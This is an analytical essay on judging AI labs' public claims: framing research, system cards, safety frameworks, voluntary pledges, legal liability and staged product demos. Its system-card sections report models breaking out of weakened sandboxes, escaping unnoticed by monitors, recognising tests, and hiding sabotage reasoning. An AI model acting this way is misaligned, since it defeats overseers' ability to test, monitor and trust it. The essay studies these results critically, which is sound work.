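Passages about AI's benefits and passages about its dangers both describe a technology that is about to become very powerful. A reader who accepts that AI will soon cure most diseases has less reason to doubt that it could seize the internet, and the reverse is also true. Critics can therefore call both kinds of passage hype, but both could also be accurate if the technology really is that powerful.

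Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an earlier Amodei essay, from January, that describes humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Pérez-Urbina had found claims of inevitability mainly in cheerful passages about unstoppable progress. Amodei's line is a warning, but it limits the reader's options in much the same way, because if the passage is inevitable, people can only decide how to get through it. The news site Quartz read the January essay as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement" for the company.

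In the September essay, Amodei proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. None of these fits the pattern of a risk followed by a technical fix, and all would count against techno-supremacy in Pérez-Urbina's scheme. In the November essay, Amodei also proposes legislation, but adds that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against badly built AI, which fits the pattern well. The scheme can therefore give different results for two essays by the same person, two months apart.

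Some well-informed readers rejected the hopeful parts of Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making them that small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

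### From wording to belief

Mowshowitz and Lifland write about AI for a living, so their resistance is little evidence of how a legislator with only a few minutes to read would respond. The studies of wording can't fill that gap, because none of them observed readers. They describe what people might be led to think by a text. Pérez-Urbina accepts this limit and makes no claims about effects on audiences. De and colleagues are less careful. They write that corporate communication shapes public expectations and narrows the space for accountability, but their evidence is 75 company documents, and they acknowledge that they can't be certain who the intended readers were. They suggest surveys and experiments as a next step. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which combines large-scale text analysis with interviews, describes the body of research on AI discourse at scale as still relatively small.

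The studies also have small samples (three companies, one company and seven people), and none includes a comparison with organisations outside AI. If drug companies, airlines and government safety agencies spread responsibility just as widely in their public documents, the habit is common to large organisations and an official can learn little about AI labs from it.

Several of the researchers also started from a critical position. De and colleagues wanted to caution their field against legitimising corporate framings, and LaCroix and colleagues write that the purpose of both utopian and catastrophic talk about AI is to accumulate capital. Their politics don't refute their findings, but when one person decides whether "surgical" means prudent or obstructive, someone with other sympathies might have labelled the same sentence differently. A critic and a lab employee could test this by labelling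 the documents separately and publishing how often they agreed.

A researcher who starts from a critical position can also mistake an accurate claim for hype. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) criticised talk of AI "agency" and "autonomy" as misleading and said that all existing systems, including large language models, were undoubtedly built for specific tasks. By mid-2026, as Amodei described in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies and making similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Rehak was right to insist that companies remain responsible for what their systems do. But an official who had learned from the paper to see AI as a tool that pursues only the goals people set for it would have been badly prepared for the attack on Hugging Face.

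## Checks of system cards and safety pledges against evidence and conduct

A reader can check whether a lab's reassurance is accurate by examining the tests behind it or by comparing the lab's promises with its conduct. Both are hard because the lab usually ran the tests, wrote the promises and keeps most of the records. Outsiders have still done a fair amount of checking, mostly with material the labs published.

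### How a test becomes a summary sentence

An official who opens a system card will probably remember a sentence from its summary, such as the statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low".

To write a sentence like this, a lab chooses a threat, designs a test, obtains a score, compares it with a threshold, makes a judgement and summarises the result. The biology section of Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is a good example. Mythos 5.2 is the version that approved organisations can use for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main biology results.

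| Step | Mythos 5.2 and biology | Choice that could favour a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Help with making novel chemical or biological weapons, a level of ability that Anthropic calls CB-2 | Leaving a threat out, or defining it so narrowly that few models could pose it |
| Test | Teams used the model on set research scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria | Using tasks unlike the real threat, or giving the model too little help to show what it can do |
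| Score | No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Stressing the low number over the rising one |
| Threshold | Mowshowitz could not tell what score would have been too high | Drawing the line after seeing the scores |
| Judgement | Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2 | Resolving doubts in the model's favour |
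| Summary | The model is below the higher biology threshold | Dropping the caveats |

The right-hand column lists opportunities, and nothing in the card shows that Anthropic took them. But even an honest lab can make mistakes at each step. If it has a 90% chance of not missing a dangerous model at each of the five steps before the summary, it will detect only 59% of dangerous models (0.9^5) and call the other 41% low-risk. If it also calls 95% of safe models low-risk, the likelihood ratio of its reassurance is about 2.3, not much better than the 1.58 for the self-interested lab in the earlier example.

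Weak tests are also a problem in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. METR (2026) reported that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and that METR would need to develop harder ones. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

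Labs can include outside evaluations in their system cards to make the cards more credible, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.2. According to a note on METR's website (METR, 2026), METR received no payment for the work. It tested the model through Anthropic's programming interface, received some information from the company and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's own opinion but less than a report that Anthropic could not edit.

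A lab can choose which scores to report. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 "on every prompt injection evaluation we report". (A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that a model reads.) This claim covers only the reported tests, so its accuracy does not depend on how many Anthropic ran. As in the disclosure games, the reader would need a list of all the tests the lab ran to check for selective reporting.

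Labs can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. A lab may have good reasons to revise a threshold, for instance if the old one measured the wrong thing. But outsiders have to work out whether the new threshold is stricter, looser or just different, which matters most when a model is close to it.

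AI research was such a case in the autumn. Anthropic thought Opus 5.5 was below the threshold partly because its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected strongly when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. With estimates like these, whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold depends mostly on who makes the judgement and how they treat uncertainty.

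Mowshowitz calls such decisions "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about the data. He still thinks most of the decisions are good. He agrees with Anthropic about biology but wants it to make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He tentatively accepts that the risk from misalignment was low, but thinks Anthropic got the answer on AI research wrong.

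Anthropic's August *Risk Report* sets out the company's reasoning on misalignment in more detail, as numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". The report words four supporting claims more weakly, using "unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. These claims cover experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training processes Anthropic used and the results of its alignment tests.

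Several moderately good reasons can add up to a very good one, but only if the same problem wouldn't undermine them all. For example, if a model can recognise a test, Anthropic's past experience and its latest results may both look better than they should. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, under the heading that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### The sandbox result for Claude Mythos 5.2

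Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, complicates one of the most encouraging results in the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach, and counted how often models used files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, the June model.

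The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, emphasizes the improvement. The rate of sandbox-breaking did fall to about a thirteenth of its earlier level. But Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, had already scored 3.3%, so Mythos 5.2 behaved about as well as the model before it. Both comparisons are accurate, and a lab or a journalist can considerably change readers' impressions by choosing between them.

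Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and warned that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a high rate of such suspicion in its own tests of a pre-release version, which it presents in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng reported the paper's figures for Mythos 5.2. Those figures and Anthropic's results include four percentages that seem as if they should be consistent with one another.

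| Tester and test | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weakened sandbox | Scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files | 3.1% |
| Anthropic, behavioural audit | Transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice | 43% |
| AISI, pre-release test | Cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| AISI, simulated sandbox | Attempts that escaped without setting off an alarm, leaving out refusals | 45% |

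Multiplying 3.1% by 96% gives the share of scenarios in which the model both broke the rules and suspected a test, about 3%, only if the two events are unrelated. A worried reader wants to know whether they are related, and the calculation can't show this because it assumes they are not.

Even if both figures came from the same test, they would show very little about how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. For example, in 1,000 scenarios, a model might consider that it may be in a test 960 times and break the rules 31 times. Its violation rate in the 40 scenarios where it suspected nothing could then be anywhere from 0%, if all 31 violations happened among the 960, to 78%, if they all happened among the 40. To narrow that range, a reader would need to know how many of the 31 violations happened when the model considered that it might be in a test.

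The figures came from different tests, so they don't support the range from 0% to 78%. The organisations used different scenarios, AISI tested a pre-release version, and suspicion might be much more common in some settings than in others.

The 96% figure counts the cases in which the model considered whether it was being tested, not only those in which it was sure. A careful person might also wonder about this in a suspicious situation. The figure would be more worrying if the model seldom suspected a test in ordinary use, because it could then use the difference to behave well only in tests. If it suspected a test just as often during real work, the suspicion would give it little reason to behave differently there.

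AISI's 45% does not contradict Anthropic's 3.1%, because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic measured how often a model strayed beyond its limits. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox and measured how often they did so unnoticed by a monitoring program that watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. The 45% comes from the weakest of the simulated sandboxes and a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Earlier models had managed less than 15%. Ifeng also reported that Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of all its runs in the same experiment. If it refused at that rate in the weakest sandbox too, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape, since the 45% applies only to the remaining 36% of runs, in which the model did not refuse.

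The audit figure of 43% comes closest to measuring whether awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read a network's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice. The corresponding figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

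Cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might hold back from stealing a password, which would make the published rate too low, or it might take the password because it treats the scenario as only a game, which would make the rate too high.

A reader may reasonably conclude that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of this particular sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did, and that Anthropic has probably fixed something. Opus 5.5 had nearly the same violation rate with a lower awareness score, which slightly supports the view that the improvement isn't all pretence, but those scores also come from separate tests. The results don't show that the model would break the rules in 3.1% of real tasks, or even in at most 3.1%.

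A better experiment would suppress the model's awareness of being tested and run the same scenarios again. Researchers can attempt this through steering, which alters the network's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have enough access to do this, and notes that steering was part of the evaluation of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Apollo warns that without such access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

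Moving tests out of the lab won't solve this problem by itself. AISI describes evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its own work. Reading a model's written reasoning also has limits. AISI looked at cases in which Mythos Preview had already reasoned about sabotage and was continuing it. In 65% of them, the model's reasoning did not match how it presented the work, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models.

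### What unflattering results are worth

Cheema could make this criticism only because Anthropic published the 43% figure. Much of what critics know about Claude models also comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. Mowshowitz's account of the biology tests, for example, consists largely of quotations from the system card, including Anthropic's description of the model's "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

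Other cards include results that reflect poorly on the lab's own model. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that the model, tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. The model had also become worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised a risk rating to "low rather than very low" and reported that the model was less honest under pressure. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in how well monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

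Anthropic also corrects its system cards in public. Two days after releasing Mythos 5, it listed changes at the front of that model's *System Card* (2026). One fixed a minor error in the description of a chart, and another replaced "max effort" with "high effort" as the setting that produced the model's best result on a business simulation. Such small corrections are reassuring because they suggest that someone rechecked the card after its release.

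These disclosures are good evidence against the idea that system cards are just advertising. A lab's bad news is also more informative than its good news, by the reasoning in the section on theory. It's harder to say how far the disclosures should raise confidence in the rest of the card. A lab risks little by admitting that its model helps with surveillance a bit too readily, because no threshold depends on that result. It would take more courage to publish a result that forced the lab to delay a release, so a sceptical reader should look for unflattering results among the tests that can affect a release.

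These checks may also punish candour. A lab that publishes a 300-page card gives critics more material than one that publishes two pages, which may be criticised only for brevity. Officials who count the embarrassing stories about each company could easily mistake the most open one for the most dangerous.

### What safety frameworks allow

Labs use system cards to report on existing models and safety frameworks to state what they will do about future ones. Readers can check a framework by asking what it would stop the lab from doing.

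Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. They compared the risks it covers with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository. They then classified its provisions by how strongly each one pushes OpenAI's leaders, its internal safety advisers and a board committee to act, based on whether it merely allows an action or encourages, requests or demands it.

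OpenAI's framework gives priority to evaluating three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Coggins and colleagues count 21 of the 24 categories as having lower priority. This count makes the framework look worse than it is, because the categories include unequal performance across groups and environmental harm, while OpenAI presents the framework as one part of its safety work, aimed at severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

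More seriously, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can reject the safeguards recommended by the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and also appoints the group's members. Under the framework, leaders "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". The board's safety committee oversees these decisions. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the chief executive could release a model with more dangerous abilities, especially if another developer had already released one.

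Some of their other conclusions depend on the method. They reserve "demand" for a requirement that nobody can work around, which no company policy could satisfy, and then say that the framework is only a PDF file and demands nothing. They also say that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models with a "Medium" ability to enable severe harm. Their evidence is that OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying these had played no operational part in its work. "Allows" would be a fairer word. OpenAI's conduct fits that weaker reading, since it had released o1 after rating it "Medium" for biological and chemical risk and for persuasion.

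*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies in less depth. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and published each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get by copying the best practice in the group on each criterion.

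| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as security and safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column is more useful than the ranking. A lab may fairly object that nobody knows how to quantify the risk from a future AI model, and the low ceiling of 39% for analysis gives that objection some support. The objection doesn't apply to governance, where other companies in the group have already written down much better arrangements. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer.

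Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without stating how to measure it. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards without any company breaking a promise. Some commitments had weakened between versions, and without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider could not easily tell whether a revision was justified.

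The scores measure what the companies wrote, and the researchers warn that practice may differ. A lab with a well-drafted document would score well even if it were careless in practice, and a careful lab would score badly if its document lacked detail. SaferAI also helped design the standard it used to grade the companies, so a score of 34% means that a company met about a third of what SaferAI wanted to see, not that it has a 34% chance of being safe.

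### An audit of the White House pledges

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and label AI-generated content. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether all 16 companies kept their commitments.

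The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators by taking phrases directly from their text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence in its own public documents that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. They excluded news reports and leaks, supplemented their reading with an AI search tool, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

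Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had had only five months to act. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The title is about whether companies kept their promises, but the scores measure only whether they published evidence of doing so. A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies also have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, since the description might help a thief. Some of the signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to guard. The 17% is therefore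 poor evidence that security was bad.

The public could learn little from the pledges. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring them, and Wang and colleagues had to read hundreds of documents to reconstruct what had happened. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. They also note that such reports could reveal whether a company changed its behaviour because of the pledge. A company that already tested its models in 2022 would have scored well on testing without doing anything new.

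*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford-led project that scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average had fallen to 40 from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. But IBM was also among the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights in the White House audit, so a company can be very open about one subject and silent about another.

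### When a false statement has legal consequences

A lab that breaks a voluntary commitment faces bad publicity at most. Some of its other statements can lead to a lawsuit or a fine, so one might expect the lab to be more careful with them.

California's SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. If a lab writes in a system card that its model broke the rules in 3.1% of scenarios when its records show 13%, it has misstated a fact that an investigator can look up. If it writes that the overall risk is "low", it has expressed a judgement, which it can defend as reasonable even if a disaster follows. The law is therefore likely to constrain the scores more than the summary sentence that busy officials rely on.

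SB 53 also fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own safety frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. That maximum is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which the law's heavier duties begin. More importantly, a specific promise is much easier to violate than a vague one. For example, if a framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety advisers, doing so doesn't violate it. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise it to remove firm commitments, and the law would then make frameworks less informative unless regulators also set minimum standards for their contents.

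Investors have stronger protection. Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus falls under US securities law, which makes a company liable for material misstatements and misleading omissions in its offering documents, even innocent ones. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. That principle suggests that a company that tells investors its model is safe should also tell them if the model often suspected it was being tested.

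However, a prospectus is not a neutral standard for checking a system card. A lab benefits from sounding reassuring in a card, but it has a reason to list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about. A long list of frightening risks may therefore reflect legal caution more than private alarm. Nor does it contradict a card that rates the same risks as low, since a prospectus lists things that could happen and a card estimates how likely they are. A contradiction would involve facts, such as a test result or an incident that appears in one document and is missing from the other.

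Safety claims to consumers also carry legal risk. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

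The allegations are unproven, but OpenAI's reply doesn't settle them, because protections can lead the industry and still be inadequate. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in frameworks that measure risk against competitors. The suits also concern harm to individual users, which safety frameworks cover less than bioweapons and cyberattacks. If the suits go to trial, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They could then compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew at the time, which no outside researcher has been able to do from published documents.

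## Product demonstrations and promotional films

A product demonstration doesn't give critics a percentage to dispute, as Anthropic's sandbox result for Mythos 5.2 did. The audience watches the product succeed, usually once, at a task the company chose. If the demonstration is a film, the company also chose the take and edited the footage.

### What one success shows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer thinks a new AI assistant is equally likely to be good, completing a task 95% of the time, or poor, completing it 20% of the time. The viewer then sees it succeed.

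| How the company got the success | Chance with the good assistant | Chance with the poor assistant | Belief that it is the good one, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, live | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Up to ten private attempts, showing one that worked | Almost 100% | 89% | 53% |
| Five attempts in a row, live, all successful | 77% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

The first two rows can produce exactly the same film. A poor assistant that fails 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.8^10), so a company that films ten takes will probably get a successful one. Viewers who don't account for the discarded takes will be 83% confident in the assistant when they should be 53% confident, even though the footage is genuine.

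A live demonstration prevents a company from hiding its product's failures only if the company doesn't know in advance which tasks will work. If an assistant always succeeds at one kind of task and always fails at four others, the company can find the one that works in rehearsal and use it in every show.

In the 1980s, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments, whose results the experimenters don't yet know, from displays, which they stage once they are confident of the result. He was discussing a British test in which a train hit a flask for spent nuclear fuel at 100 miles per hour in front of television cameras. Most AI keynotes are displays in Collins's sense.

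A demonstration can be good evidence that something is possible, which is sometimes all an official needs to know. A model that writes a working cyberattack once in ten attempts is a security problem, because the attacker can discard the failures, but a medical chatbot that gives the right dose that rarely is useless. A single success is therefore better evidence of danger from misuse than of a product's reliability.

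### Google's Duplex calls, 2018

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of an automated assistant called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. He told the audience they would hear it "actually calling a real salon". The voice was so lifelike that the staff who answered gave no sign of noticing it was a machine.

Reporters soon questioned the demo. Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) pointed out that neither business gave its name when it answered, neither asked for the customer's contact details, and neither recording seemed to have background noise. Axios called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and all of them gave their names immediately. Axios offered to keep the two businesses' identities secret if Google would name them. Google refused, and did not answer questions about whether the recordings had been edited.

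The restaurant call, at least, turned out to be genuine. Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* quoted an unnamed source who said that Google had edited some recordings to protect the businesses' identities, which would explain the missing names. An update to PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* reported that staff at a restaurant in Saratoga, California, had confirmed that Google called without warning and made the booking. *Data Sheet—Google’s Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2018) described how Google hired two restaurants for a day in June and let reporters take calls from Duplex.

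None of this showed how often Duplex worked without help. The first figures came a year later, in The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). Google told the newspaper that a person placed about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest, so the machine handled about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85).

People made three of the reporters' four successful bookings. The reporters concluded that humans still largely operated Duplex, which doesn't fit Google's figures, but four bookings, two of them at the same restaurant, are weak evidence for that. Google said it used people partly out of caution, for instance when it wasn't sure that a restaurant took reservations. But an audience that had heard two smooth calls in 2018 had no reason to suspect that there was a call centre.

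A company can choose what a demonstration shows but has less control over which issues the audience takes from it. The Duplex demonstration drew attention to a problem that Google had not meant to advertise. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) described outrage alongside the admiration, and Bloomberg reported that critics objected to a machine posing as a human. Two days after the demonstration, Google said that Duplex would be "appropriately identified" on calls.

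### Google's Gemini video, 2023

Google's film *Hands-on with Gemini*, released on 6 December 2023, was much less accurate. Google's staff had typed their prompts and given Gemini still images from the footage, but the film made it look as if the new model was watching a person draw, play games and do tricks in front of a camera, and talking with them aloud.

On the same day, Google published *How it's Made*, a guide in which its creative director, Chen (2023), explains the prompts. Readers can use it with Google's statements in the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* to compare the video with the prompts scene by scene.

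| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | A hand makes gestures in silence, and Gemini quickly names the game | Showed Gemini all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing and added the hint that it was a game |
| Planets | Gemini corrects the order of the Sun, Saturn and Earth | Told Gemini to consider the distance from the Sun |
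| Cups | Gemini follows a hidden ball as the cups move | Told Gemini where the ball was, worked through two swaps as examples, then showed it images of a third |
| Rubber duck | Gemini identifies the duck's material after hearing about a squeak | Showed a still image and typed that the duck squeaked when squeezed |
| World map | Gemini invents a guessing game | Typed the rules of the game, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

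The edits removed the evidence of how much help the model needed. When Chen showed Gemini the closed fist alone, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. He also wrote that Gemini "won't always" get the cup trick right and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it, but he didn't say how often. Readers of his guide would still have had a fairly accurate idea of the model, unlike people who watched only the film.

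According to TechCrunch, Google said in a notice with the film that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The link to Chen's guide was in the video's description, but viewers had to click for more to see it. The columnist Parmy Olson then reported in Bloomberg that the film didn't show a live conversation. The film had a million views within about a day.

Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot, defended the film as "completely real" at a conference five days after its release (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She said that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had shortened some parts. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, defended the film as an illustration of what products built with Gemini "could look like".

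The two defences conflict, because Hsiao defended the film as a record of what Gemini did and Vinyals defended it as a sketch of a future product. Viewers would probably have forgiven a sketch if Google had labelled it as one, as TechCrunch acknowledged. TechCrunch went slightly too far in calling the film "fake", because it accepted that Gemini had apparently produced the answers. Google misrepresented the exchange that led to those answers.

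Google later labelled its demonstrations more carefully. According to Google DeepMind's page for *Project Astra*, a prototype assistant that watches through a phone camera or glasses, the company filmed every demonstration in one continuous take and in real time. Filming this way rules out the kind of editing that drew criticism in 2023, but the company could still have chosen the best of several takes.

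### A sketched website reaches the Senate

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a live broadcast for software developers. *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* (Capelouto, 2023) describes how Greg Brockman, the company's president, drew a rough website design in a notebook and photographed it with his phone. According to Beebom's *OpenAI GPT-4*, he asked the model for brief code that would turn the page into a website and replace its placeholder jokes with real ones. The model produced a working page with buttons that revealed the jokes. According to a post reproduced on CodePen's blog, the broadcast received 1.5 million views in 20 hours.

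Two months later, on 16 May, Senator Richard Durbin, chair of the Judiciary Committee, spoke at the first of a series of Senate hearings on AI. He called AI's positive potential "enormous", according to the transcript in the committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). His first example was that "an idea you can sketch for a website on a napkin" could generate functioning code, and his second was the discovery of new drugs.

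Brockman had used a notebook, so the napkin is a clue to how the story spread. The Taiwanese technology site 電腦王阿達 reproduced a social media post from launch day that already called the drawing a "napkin sketch". A headline three days later, *GPT-4 can instantly turn a paper napkin sketch in website* (Singh, 2023), used the same wording. Durbin, or whoever prepared his remarks, probably heard about the demonstration secondhand. But people often speak of ideas sketched on napkins, so the shared wording could be a coincidence. Durbin didn't name OpenAI or GPT-4.

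The retelling also left out that most people could not yet try GPT-4's image feature, which OpenAI had not released to the public in March. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), dated 25 September, four months after the hearing, described image input as a capability the company was making "broadly available". During those months, a senator's staff would have had trouble testing whether the feature worked on a messier drawing or a more complicated website.

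Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Durbin's remark as an example of senators accepting the industry's account of AI's benefits. She argues that senators often dropped the uncertainty that witnesses had expressed. Durbin's mention of cancer supports this argument, since OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same hearing that current systems could not yet help to cure it, but his mention of the website supports it less well, because GPT-4 had in fact built the website. Leach also ends the quotation just before Durbin called the danger of AI "profound, as well".

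The demonstration very likely reached the chairman of a powerful committee, at least secondhand, and gave him an example to use. Nothing in the transcript shows that it changed his mind about AI or about any bill. He credited experts he had heard from with his view that AI might be a fundamentally different kind of technology. The joke website was a convenient example, perhaps because everyone in the room could picture it.

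Politicians can stage demonstrations too. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software trained on his speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. This was also a single chosen success, but one was enough to support his warning, because a forger needs only one convincing recording.

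### AlphaGo and state funding

The strongest claim that a demonstration influenced government is about AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. The match was far better evidence of ability than any of the product demonstrations, because it was live, lasted five games, and was played against an opponent who was trying to make the program fail.

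Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced about 1 trillion won, then around $860 million, for AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. This is much more direct evidence of influence than Durbin's napkin, because the president named the event and the funding announcement came so soon afterward.

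But a five-year programme takes more than two days to plan. South Korea's science ministry had been planning an AI research institute before the match, and some of the money may not have been new. Park also had a reason to present her government as responding quickly to such a widely watched event. The match probably brought the announcement forward and made it easier to win support for the programme. It may also have made the programme larger, but confirming that would require the ministry's budget drafts from before March 2016.

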